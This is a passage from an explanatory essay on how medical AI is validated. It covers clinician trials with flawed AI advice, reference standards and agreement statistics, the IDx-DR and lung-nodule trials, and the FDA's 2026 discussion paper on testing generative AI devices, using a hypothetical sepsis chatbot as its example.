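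A trial in Pakistan led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi (2025) tested how flawed advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnoses. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received correct advice on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The doctors were free to ignore the advice. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

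### Explanation or validation?

Before most of these experiments, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that medicine should rely less on explanations of single outputs. According to MIT News, they think explanation methods can describe broadly how a system works but are unreliable for individual decisions. A heat map over the lower lung doesn't show whether the model detected an infection or something else in the same place, so the doctor supplies a medical reason by intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want developers to test models rigorously, on data from the original hospitals and from others. Medicine already accepts some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work.

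Testing a model on local patients can reveal failures that heat maps don't show. When Chapagai and colleagues moved one model from its training hospital to Stanford, its sensitivity for enlarged hearts fell from 41% to 14%, and for fluid in the lung tissue from 42% to under 1%. A few hundred local X-rays with reliable diagnoses would reveal this drop, but heat maps shown beside reported findings would not, because the model reported nothing in the patients it missed. A table of false alarms by age would likewise have exposed the bias in Jabbour's pneumonia model before any clinician used it.

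People want explanations to help them judge individual cases, which validation can't do. A nurse who knows a sepsis score's error rates still can't tell from them whether a particular patient's score of 87 is a false alarm.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) reply in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* that hospitals don't have to choose between a well-tested model and an explained one, since a model can be both. They add that clinical trials often enrol unrepresentative patients and go out of date. Their reply is right but incomplete, because US device law does present a choice by letting some software skip the FDA's review if it explains its advice well enough.

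#### Finding faults during development

Explanations have exposed models that learned the wrong thing. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. If visiting habits changed, its predictions would go wrong. Researchers also used heat maps and other methods to show that models for detecting Covid-19 on chest X-rays relied on features unrelated to the disease. Cinà and colleagues say that developers discard most models before testing because explanations show they are clinically implausible, though they give no figures.

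A developer can study thousands of explanations at leisure and look for a pattern, and Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help at this general level. The experiments with clinicians barely test this use.

#### Explaining records rather than images

Cinà and colleagues also argue that the criticism applies mainly to images, because a pixel, unlike a glucose level, has no meaning by itself. If an explanation attributes a sepsis score of 87 to a pulse of 300, the nurse will see that someone has mistyped the pulse.

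Jabbour's study did not test this kind of explanation, but *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* comes closer to doing so. Nineteen intensive care doctors examined six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, before and after seeing an AI recommendation that was either safe or unsafe. The doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not spend longer on any of the four kinds of explanation when the advice was unsafe. They seem to have judged the dose against their own knowledge. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the explanations, and none of the cases depended on a mistyped number.

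#### Contesting a decision

A patient who challenges a decision needs to know what influenced it in her own case, which she can't learn from a model's average sensitivity. *Context-dependent Explainability and Contestability for Trustworthy Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes a method that combines explainability and contestability, so that clinicians can use explanations to identify and dispute misclassifications, in this case by models that recognise illnesses in preterm babies.

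Studies of clinicians making quick judgements provide little evidence about this, because a patient or her lawyer has weeks to study an explanation. The planted-hint tests are more relevant. If a chatbot's stated reasons leave out the mistaken referral letter that produced its answer, the patient will dispute the wrong thing.

#### Better design and training

Perhaps the explanations failed because they were badly designed or because nobody had taught clinicians to use them. *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) treats transparency as a relationship between an algorithm and its users, so developers must test explanations on the people who will read them. Cinà and colleagues point out that researchers often misuse statistical tests too, and that the usual remedy is better training.

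Training might help clinicians catch wrong advice, since two-thirds of the participants in Jabbour's study didn't know that a model could be biased. Qazi's trial weakens this idea, because trained doctors still scored about 12 points lower when the advice was flawed. The trial had no untrained group, though, so it can't show how much the course helped. Favourable results for explanations often come from easier tests. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice was correct.

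Trials in real care are still scarce, according to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review. A fair trial of whether training helps clinicians use explanations would randomise them to training or none, and to advice with or without explanations. The advice would be wrong about as often as the real product's, and the researchers would count the errors each group caught and the correct advice each group rejected.

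## How is an AI's agreement with expert clinicians tested?

To test its software, a maker compares the software's answers with a set of answers accepted as correct. Laboratory tests can supply these for some conditions. For many others, including sepsis, no single test settles the diagnosis, so the maker uses the conclusions that experienced clinicians reached from the patients' records or images. The software's score then depends partly on which clinicians the maker chose, what it showed them and how it settled their disagreements.

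### Building the reference standard

The reference standard is the set of right answers for a test, based on the best available account of each patient's true condition. If a company tests a sepsis score on stored hospital records, for example, the reference standard is whether each patient had sepsis. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists what a maker should document about its reference standard.

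The company first has to define the clinical task. "Does this patient have sepsis now?" and "Will this patient develop sepsis within six hours?" can have different right answers for the same record, so the reference standard has to address the same question as the software. Some tasks need more than a yes-or-no answer. If a program outlines tumours on scans, the experts have to draw outlines too.

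Then it chooses the cases, which should resemble the intended patients and include the difficult ones. Almost any score would look good on a mixture of healthy people and patients in septic shock. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls this problem spectrum bias and also warns against discarding inconclusive results. The draft guidance describes two imaginary phone apps that use the same model to diagnose a skin disease. One looks more accurate because it rejects more photographs as too poor to judge, and many of those were hard to diagnose. The FDA suggests counting the rejected cases and recalculating the results as if the software had got all of them wrong.

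Next, the company recruits clinicians to judge the records. The FDA asks how many clinicians took part, what qualifications they had, what information they received and what grading protocol (written rules for judging a case) they followed. The reference standard is generally better when the clinicians have more information, so they can look at blood culture results that came back two days later, for example, even though the software never had them. If the company also wants to compare the software with clinicians, it needs a second group who see only what the software had.

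The reviewers must not see the software's output. If a nurse wrote "sepsis alarm, score 87" in the notes, the company has to remove that line, because reviewers who read it may agree with the software for that reason. The FDA also recommends that people label data without knowing one another's decisions.

Under the draft guidance, the company should also report how much the clinicians' judgements varied. It measures variation between clinicians by giving several of them the same records, and variation within a clinician by giving the same person some of the records again weeks later. The company should say whether the variation is normal for that kind of task, how much uncertainty remains in the reference standard, and how it handled cases that the clinicians could not decide. It also has to describe its adjudication, the procedure that reduces several clinicians' judgements of a case to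 one answer.

Before scoring the software, the company sets a pass mark and justifies it clinically. The FDA wants it to compare the pass mark with the lower end of the confidence interval, not with the measured figure. Suppose the pass mark for sensitivity is 80%. If the software finds 85 of 100 sepsis cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 91%, so it fails. If it finds 340 of 400, which is the same 85%, the interval runs from about 81% to 88%, so it passes. The company then scores one fixed version of the software. If the company adjusted the alarm threshold after seeing the results and rescored the same records, the second result would be a poor guide to how the software performs on new patients.

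### Measuring agreement

If the clinicians' answers are good enough to count as a reference standard, the company reports sensitivity and specificity. If it has only a weaker comparison, such as one doctor's opinion or an older test, the FDA asks it in 2007 guidance to report positive and negative percent agreement instead. Positive percent agreement is the share of the comparison's positive cases that the software also calls positive, and negative percent agreement is the same for negative cases. These are calculated the same way as sensitivity and specificity, but the different names are meant to show that the comparison itself may be wrong.

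Suppose the software and a panel of experts judge 100 records.

| | Experts: sepsis | Experts: no sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Software: sepsis | 5 | 5 |
| Software: no sepsis | 5 | 85 |

The software and the experts agree on 90 of the 100 records, so raw agreement is 90%. Positive agreement is only 5 out of 10, or 50%, and negative agreement is 85 out of 90, or 94%. The software missed half of the cases that the experts found, but raw agreement, like accuracy, is still high because most patients do not have sepsis.

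Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the software and the experts each label 10% of the records as sepsis. If their labels were unrelated, they would agree on "sepsis" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of records and on "no sepsis" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A program that never raised an alarm would get 0.

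Kappa is hard to interpret because it changes with how common the condition is. If the experts had found sepsis in 50 of the 100 records, and the software had again missed five cases and raised five false alarms, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review, reports that a Spanish eye-screening tool reached a kappa of 0.818 with ophthalmologists. That is high, but kappa alone doesn't show how many patients in need of referral the tool missed. The FDA discourages makers from using kappa or overall agreement on its own, and asks them to report positive and negative agreement with confidence intervals, along with the full two-by-two table.

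None of these measures shows that the software is right. In a numerical example in the 2007 guidance, a new test and an older method agree on 211 of 220 people, but both give the wrong result for 7 of them. The new test's positive agreement with the older method is 90.9%, but its true sensitivity is 86.3%. If the study had included four times as many healthy people, positive agreement would have fallen to 76.8%, although neither test had become worse.

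#### Re-judging only the disagreements

If the software and the experts agree on 90 of 100 records, the FDA considers it invalid to have a senior specialist review only the ten disagreements and then correct the results table, even if the specialist is always right. Nobody re-examines the other 90 records, some of which both the software and the experts may have got wrong, so the revised agreement can only stay the same or rise.

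Measured agreement would rise even if the company decided the disagreements by tossing a coin. On average, half of the ten would be settled in the software's favour, raising raw agreement from 90% to 95% and positive agreement from 50% to 75%. A valid check would also send the specialist a random sample of the records on which the software and the experts agreed, and adjust the calculation for the sampling. This problem doesn't arise when a specialist settles disagreements among the experts themselves without seeing the software's answers.

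### When the experts disagree

Individual specialists often differ from a panel or a specialist reading centre. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looked into patients' eyes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina. Their average sensitivity in the three studies was 33%, 34% and 73%, measured against a standard method of grading photographs. *Synapse Lung Nodule AI*, an FDA summary copied on the website of Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, describes a radiology study in which 15 chest specialists looked for lung nodules on 300 scans. Their average AUROC was 0.768, where 0.5 is chance, measured against the majority opinion of three other chest specialists.

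These figures don't directly measure how often two experts disagree. The ophthalmologists saw a living eye briefly, while the graders could take their time over photographs, so part of the gap comes from the method. The radiology figure is a closer comparison, because both groups had the same speciality and judged the same scans. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, radiologists sometimes marked a finding outside the outline that other radiologists had drawn.

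Errors in the reference standard lower the score of good software. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the reviewer who sets the reference standard has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The reviewer labels 90 of the sick patients and 90 of the well ones as having sepsis. Software that is right about every patient would flag only half of those 180, so its positive agreement with the reviewer would be 50%, and it would appear to miss half of all cases.

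If three reviewers with the same accuracy make their mistakes independently, the majority correctly classifies 97.2% of both sick and well patients, and the perfect software's positive agreement rises to 79%. But doctors who trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. Software trained on their labels may learn those mistakes too, and could then score higher than the perfect software.

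#### Vote, discussion or a third opinion

Makers combine the experts' answers in several ways. Innolitics recommends taking the majority answer of three readers, or having a third reader settle disagreements between two, partly because both methods avoid costly meetings. Its summary of another device's file suggests that the maker counted a scan as positive if any of the three experts outlined a finding.

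The rule for combining the experts' readings can greatly change the result. Suppose three radiologists read 100 scans. All three see a nodule on 8 scans, two see one on 4, one sees one on 10, and nobody sees one on the other 78. The software flags all 8 of the first group, 3 of the 4, 3 of the 10, and 2 of the 78.

| Rule for a positive scan | Positive scans | Flagged by the software | Negative scans cleared |
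|---|---|---|---|
| All three radiologists agree | 8 | 8 (100%) | 84 of 92 (91%) |
| At least two agree | 12 | 11 (92%) | 83 of 88 (94%) |
| Any one is enough | 22 | 14 (64%) | 76 of 78 (97%) |

The software and the radiologists are the same in every row, but a maker could truthfully report a sensitivity of 100% or 64% depending on the rule. It should therefore choose the rule before the test and publish it.

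Discussing cases to reach a consensus can correct oversights, because a radiologist who missed a small nodule will usually accept it once a colleague points it out. But the most senior or confident expert may persuade the others to accept a mistake. A sensible compromise is for the experts to record independent answers first and then discuss only the cases on which they differ. The company can then report how often they disagreed, which the consensus alone would not show.

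#### Biopsy and follow-up

Sometimes an AI can be tested against confirmed diagnoses instead of experts' opinions, which is a stronger test. According to Innolitics, the maker of RevealAI-Lung, which helps radiologists judge whether a lung nodule is likely to be cancer, used only nodules whose diagnosis a pathologist had confirmed or that two years of monitoring had shown to be benign. Innolitics also describes a test of 1,019 mammograms by the makers of MammoSightAI, which sorts mammograms by urgency. They used later imaging to confirm that patients without cancer were healthy.

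A biopsy shows whether a nodule is cancer, but a radiologist's first task is to notice the nodule, and most nodules are benign. A panel's opinion is therefore a reasonable standard for software that only finds nodules. It would be a poor substitute for the pathology report when testing software that predicts cancer, because a cancer that looked benign to all three experts would count as benign.

Biopsy also introduces bias, because doctors take tissue mainly from patients they already suspect have the disease. A test set that includes only patients with a definite diagnosis leaves out many of the unclear cases for which doctors most want help. Follow-up covers more patients but takes time, and some don't return.

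### Testing the software alone: the IDx-DR trial

The simplest design compares the software's answers with the reference standard and involves no clinician. It suits software that acts without a clinician reading the image. The best-known example is the 2017 trial of IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina.

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 US primary care practices between January and July 2017. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the trial excluded people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. IDx, the software's maker, paid for the trial, and the FDA had input into its design. An outside company locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx from seeing the results until the data were final.

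Existing staff at each practice, who had never photographed an eye, received four hours of training. They took two photographs of each eye and sent them to the software, which reported whether it had detected more than mild retinopathy or that the images were too poor to assess. After three failed attempts, the staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried again.

Certified photographers then took a second set of images for the reference standard. It consisted of three-dimensional photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the first set, and an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the retina's thickness. Three experienced readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has graded eye images for many major drug trials, graded the photographs on an established severity scale without knowing the software's results. The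 majority determined the final grade.

To pass, the software had to show sensitivity above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The trial's planners also set higher figures, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, which reflected the number of patients they expected and requirements discussed with the FDA. The trial report's abstract and the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, compare the results with these higher figures.

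| | Floor to exceed | Higher figure | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The trial results clearly exceeded the floors. Specificity also exceeded the higher figure, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial did not prove that the true sensitivity exceeds 85%. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance asks makers to use the lower end of the interval, and by that standard IDx-DR would have failed a pass mark of 85% for sensitivity.

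The results come from 819 patients. The software found 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. Of the other 81 participants, 8 did not complete the procedures, 40 had no complete grading from the reading centre, and 33 had images that the software could not judge. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all 40 ungraded patients. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, both still above the floors. This calculation left out the 33 patients whose images the software could not judge, 10 of whom had the disease. That is defensible because the product's instructions are to retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist.

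The software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with abnormal new blood vessels.

Even this careful reference standard was incomplete, because the readers had identified from the photographs only 6 of the 19 patients whose OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. The software flagged 16 of the 19. When Abràmoff and colleagues added the OCT results to the reference standard, the software's sensitivity was 85.9%, close to the original figure.

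An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in an earlier laboratory study. The experts in that study graded the same flat photographs that the software analysed, so they could not count disease that was not visible in them. The 2017 test used experienced photographers and a wider view of the retina, which made it harder and also closer to what a patient would want to know.

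In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI it had authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the image. It also required later products of the same type to report how much their results vary with the user and the camera. In IDx-DR's test, different operators using different cameras took 240 sets of images of 24 people, and the results agreed 99.6% of the time. The maker has since renamed the product LumineticsCore, according to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*.

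*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a later Dutch study in which three retinal specialists graded patients' images on two established scales. IDx-DR's sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 91% on one scale and 68% on the other, presumably because the scales set different thresholds for referral. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was only about 62–64%, far below the figure in the American trial. A difference in published sensitivity between two eye-screening products may therefore come from the grading scales rather than the products.

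### Testing clinicians with and without the software

Most imaging software advises a doctor who makes the final decision, so its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it helps. In a reader study, the same clinicians read the same cases with and without the software. The FDA says in draft guidance that reader studies are usually the main evidence for software that helps clinicians make decisions from images.

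Fujifilm used this design to test Synapse Lung Nodule AI, which draws boxes around possible nodules on chest scans from lung cancer screening. The FDA cleared the software on 27 May 2026. According to Innolitics, the test used 300 scans from three regions of the United States, 100 of them with at least one nodule. Three certified chest radiologists set the reference standard by what the summary calls a "consensus majority decision". The summary doesn't state whether they voted separately or talked first, or how often they disagreed, though Fujifilm may have given the FDA these details in its confidential file. The summary describes the patients as racially diverse, but it lists no race for just over half of them.

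Fifteen other chest radiologists read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart so that they would forget the first reading. Because each radiologist was compared with themselves, differences in skill between radiologists could not explain the result. With the software, their average AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.835. On a stricter measure that also required them to mark the right place, it rose from 0.723 to 0.800. They also read each scan about 46 seconds faster.

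Fujifilm also tested the software alone. It found 78.3% of nodules and made 0.76 false marks per scan, or about 228 over the whole set. So software that misses about a fifth of nodules can still help specialists if it finds some they overlook and they reject most of its false marks.

The summary concludes that the software improves radiologists' sensitivity, but it doesn't report their sensitivity. An AUROC can rise because radiologists find more nodules, because they raise fewer false alarms, or both. To estimate how many extra follow-up scans to expect, a hospital would need both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. A reader study also measures average performance in a test with no real patients, and clinicians may still accept the software's mistakes, as they did in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

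Some products need both designs. On 21 May 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised DeepView, which uses images of a burn to predict which areas are unlikely to heal within 21 days without surgery. According to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, the agency required evidence that the software is accurate on its own and that clinicians assess burns better with it than without it. Burns have an unusually good reference standard, because anyone can see after three weeks whether the wound has healed. The maker labelled its training images using biopsies, wound checks at 21 days and expert evaluation, according to AuntMinnie's *Spectral AI announces vetting completion of a burn wound imaging data set*.

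### Testing whether the software is no worse than clinicians

A maker may want to show that its software could do a clinician's task about as well as the clinician. No one can prove that the two perform exactly equally with a limited number of patients, so the maker runs a non-inferiority test. It sets a margin in advance, the largest loss of performance it considers acceptable, and tries to show that any loss is smaller.

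Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points of sensitivity. Clinicians and software judge the same 400 patients with sepsis, without seeing each other's answers. The clinicians catch 340 (85%) and the software catches 336 (84%). Both catch 310, the clinicians alone catch 30, and the software alone catches 26. The software is 1 point worse, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.7 points worse to 2.7 points better. The whole interval is within the margin, so the software passes. With half as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would run from 6.2 points worse to 4.2 points better, and the software would fail. The company has to test specificity the same way, because software can match clinicians' sensitivity by raising more alarms.

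Comparing software with clinicians requires a reference standard that doesn't come from those same clinicians. If they set the standard, they would seem nearly perfect and the software would almost certainly look worse. The clinicians also need to work under normal conditions. Matching a radiologist who had twenty seconds per scan, or a general practitioner reading scans that a specialist would normally read, is an easier test than the software's maker may suggest.

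Makers also use non-inferiority tests to compare a new product with an older one. One 2026 device, listed by Innolitics, removes bone from scans and outlines chosen structures. Its maker tested it on 234 cases against outlines that two radiologists had agreed on. Scores ran from 0 (no overlap with the radiologists' outlines) to 1 (a perfect match), and to pass, the new software could score at most 0.05 below the earlier device. Repeating such comparisons can lower standards. With enough patients, three successive products could each be 4 points worse than the one before and still pass with a 5-point margin, leaving the third 12 points below the original.

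Software can also fall within the margin when the clinicians perform poorly. If ophthalmologists catch 33% of retinopathy cases, as in one study that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, software that catches 30% could pass with a 5-point margin. IDx-DR could not have passed that way, because its trial set a fixed minimum of 75%, regardless of how doctors perform.

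## How can generative AI be compared with clinicians?

The IDx-DR trial could count right and wrong answers because the software gave one of only a few possible results. This design doesn't suit a chatbot that advises patients.

Users of a generative AI device can type anything. A woman who went home after sepsis might write that she feels "a bit off" and her heart is racing, or she might ask about her antibiotics and mention five messages later that she has hardly urinated since yesterday. The FDA regards the possible inputs and outputs of such devices as too many to sample, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

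Several answers may also be acceptable. Two good doctors would agree that she shouldn't wait until the morning, but one would tell her to ring the hospital now and the other would send her straight to the emergency department. A test that accepts only one answer would mark one of them wrong.

Chatbots also give different answers to the same question. If a chatbot answers a question safely 95% of the time, the chance that ten patients who ask it all get a safe answer is about 60% (0.95^10). A tester who asked only once would probably get a safe answer and miss the problem.

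The product may also change after the test. Most companies that make medical chatbots build them on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and rents out. If the supplier updates the model, patients are no longer using the chatbot that passed the test.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on these problems, with 26 questions for the public. According to the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA does not intend it to propose any policy change. The paper therefore gives manufacturers no rules to follow or rely on. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

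Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. The wait may be shorter this time because draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

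The FDA takes its basic idea from medical training. Medical schools and licensing boards can't test a doctor on every future patient, so they test a sample of knowledge and behaviour, supervise the doctor with real patients, and check again later. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the FDA would adapt this approach. The device's manufacturer would have to test the finished product as patients will use it, because a good result for the foundation model alone wouldn't count.

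#### Two scales of risk

The FDA's first scale measures how independently the software acts, and has four levels. At the lowest level, the software gives information, such as a heart risk score, without steering the user. At the second, it directs the user towards an action, such as going to an emergency department. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts on its own. The second scale measures how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe.

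Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash ranks low on both scales. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks much higher, although it too only provides information. Among software that acts without a doctor, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

A hypothetical chatbot for people recovering from sepsis at home asks how they feel, answers questions about their medicines, and tells them to rest, ring the clinic or go to hospital. It directs patients' actions but doesn't carry any out, so it belongs at the second level of the first scale. It is near the top of the second scale because a patient whose sepsis returns can die if the chatbot tells her to rest.

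The company couldn't lower the rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to each answer, because the FDA would judge the substance of the advice. Limiting the chatbot to explaining the discharge letter might lower it, but only if the limit held in real conversations, which can drift from information into advice. The FDA also counts harm from false alarms as well as from missed problems, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss a relapse, but it would cause needless care and anxiety, and patients would stop believing it.

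Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the scales resemble the way device makers already assess risk, by combining the probability of harm with its severity. But Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain which generative AI functions are medical devices, how the scales relate to device classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each position on the scales would require.

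#### Ten kinds of benchmark test

The first stage of testing, which the FDA calls benchmarking, uses many test questions and conversations but no patients. The paper lists ten elements, and a company would use those that fit its product's purpose and risk. The right-hand column shows how the maker of the sepsis chatbot might test each one.

| Element | Possible test for the sepsis chatbot |
|---|---|
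| Recognising emergencies | Symptoms worsen over eight messages, and testers count how many pass before it sends the patient to hospital |
| Staying within its purpose | A user pleads for a dose of sleeping pills for her husband; refusing an ordinary question about antibiotics is also a failure |
| Admitting uncertainty | A question on which guidelines conflict, where a confident answer fails |
| Clinical knowledge | Whether a new painkiller is safe with the patient's blood thinner |
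| Gathering information | Whether it asks about fever, breathing and urine when she feels "a bit off" |
| Handling numbers | Whether it queries a pulse of 700, or confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius |
| Communication | Whether people who read poorly understand the advice, and whether the wording invites blind trust |
| Consistency | The same message 20 times, then reworded |
| Performance in subgroups | The same symptoms in different dialects and levels of English |
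| Acting in several steps | If it can book appointments, whether it notices a failed booking and asks a person before cancelling one |

The company would set its methods and pass marks in advance. The people who judge the answers should be independent of both the company and the foundation model's supplier.

Lenz objects that the FDA doesn't say where the pass marks should come from. For an ordinary device, they follow from the design requirements. For a chatbot, the company would first have to decide, for example, whether it must send a patient with worsening symptoms to hospital within two messages or five. There is no agreed answer, and a long list of test elements doesn't supply one.

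The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency", which the FDA uses for the whole approach. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that makers should show how well a device performs particular tasks under its intended use, without suggesting that it has general, human-like competence. The two approaches may differ little in practice, since the FDA would choose the elements of competency according to intended use. But the Chamber has a point that people could take the label to mean broader ability. A doctor who passes an exam in one subject usually has a great deal of related knowledge, while a chatbot's skills can be much patchier.

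#### Five ways to check the results in practice

A good benchmark score may not survive contact with patients, so the FDA describes five kinds of clinical confirmation. They are listed here in order of rigour, with the sepsis chatbot as the example:

1. The company runs the chatbot on messages that past patients sent to their clinics, adding artificial ones where it has too few.
2. The chatbot receives live messages at the same time as the nurses, and the company records its answers without showing them to anyone involved in care. This is called shadow deployment.
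3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the chatbot.
4. Clinicians judge its handling of real cases, with or without knowing who or what gave the advice.
5. The company follows patients who use it, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA says that not every product would need the fifth method. For the sepsis chatbot, the first two test the first reply well but the rest of the conversation badly. If the chatbot replies to an old message by asking about fever, the record holds an answer only if a nurse asked the same question. Shadow deployment can't follow the conversation either, because the patient never sees the chatbot's question. Testing with actors would therefore be the minimum, and since a wrong answer could kill a patient, a study with real patients seems hard to avoid.

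### A panel's consensus or a typical clinician

When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests that generative AI could be compared with a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care. It could also be compared with "a median clinician in practice", meaning one who does better than half of their colleagues and worse than the rest.

Suppose actors hold 200 conversations with the sepsis chatbot, and a panel of specialists decides which advice would be acceptable in each. The chatbot gives acceptable advice in 180 conversations, or 90%. The same actors talk to 21 nurses who staff a hospital's telephone line, and the median nurse gives acceptable advice in 166, or 83%. The chatbot would fail if the FDA required 95% agreement with the panel, but it would pass if the FDA required it to do better than the median nurse, because the lower end of its 95%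 confidence interval is about 85%.

The example also shows that the second comparator depends on the first, because ranking the nurses requires some account of good advice. The remaining choice is the pass mark, which can be a fixed figure or the level clinicians actually reach. Requiring a product to match what specialists agree on after unhurried discussion could keep out one that is safer than current care. But the median clinician's performance can be a low bar if clinicians do the task badly, as ophthalmologists did in some of the retinopathy studies.

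The standard also depends on which clinicians the company recruits. The median telephone nurse, family doctor and emergency physician would each set a different one, and the company has a reason to prefer the lowest. An overall percentage can also hide whether the mistakes were too cautious or not cautious enough. A chatbot could score better overall than the median nurse but tell 12 patients with signs of relapse to stay at home when the nurse told 4. A separate limit on dangerous advice would address this, whichever comparator the FDA chose.

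DHInsights raises a different objection, that it is unclear how an average-clinician standard would fit with legal responsibility for harm. A below-average nurse's mistakes affect her own patients, and the hospital can retrain her, whereas a flaw in a chatbot can affect everyone who describes their symptoms in a certain way, in every hospital that uses it, until the company finds it. This is a reason to hold the software to a higher standard than the median clinician, at least for fatal mistakes.

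### Less certainty before sale, more checking after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. It describes three ways the company could do this: repeating the original benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watching for signs that performance is getting worse. It also asks whether AI systems could do part of the supervision.

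The appeal is partly statistical. If the sepsis chatbot gave no dangerous advice in 300 test conversations, its true rate of dangerous advice could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. At 10,000 conversations a month, a 1% rate would mean about 100 dangerous answers. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 test conversations without a failure, and clinicians would have to judge each one. After launch, the chatbot would have that many conversations within ten days.

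Innolitics strongly favours requiring less study before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of the software in one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics is paid to help companies get devices authorised, so cheaper authorisation suits its clients. But its point about versions is sound, because a study of an earlier version provides little evidence about how an updated one performs.

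Monitoring detects harm only after a patient has received bad advice, and sometimes not even then. The company can read the conversation in which its chatbot told a woman to rest, but it won't know that she died in another hospital two days later unless someone tells it. Monitoring would therefore need hospital records as well as transcripts, and the FDA would need to be able to stop the product quickly. Lenz thinks the proposed controls after sale may require new legal powers, and notes that the FDA has accepted this kind of trade in earlier guidance for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

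The trade-off looks reasonable for advice about rashes. The sepsis chatbot would be safer if a nurse read every conversation with its first few hundred patients before the company offered it more widely.

#### Confidential files on the underlying model

The company that makes the sepsis chatbot may know little about the foundation model inside it. The FDA has suggested a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, in which the model's supplier would give the agency information in confidence. The file could cover the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of people, and a commitment to give notice of updates. A device maker could refer to the file in its own application, with the supplier's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product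 is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Medical device makers are a small part of a large AI company's business, so a voluntary scheme may attract few of the suppliers that matter most. Notice of updates is probably the most valuable item, and a device maker can try to get it by contract. It can also ask the supplier to keep a particular version running, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, and the device maker would then have to repeat its benchmarks on the new one.

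### Exams written by doctors

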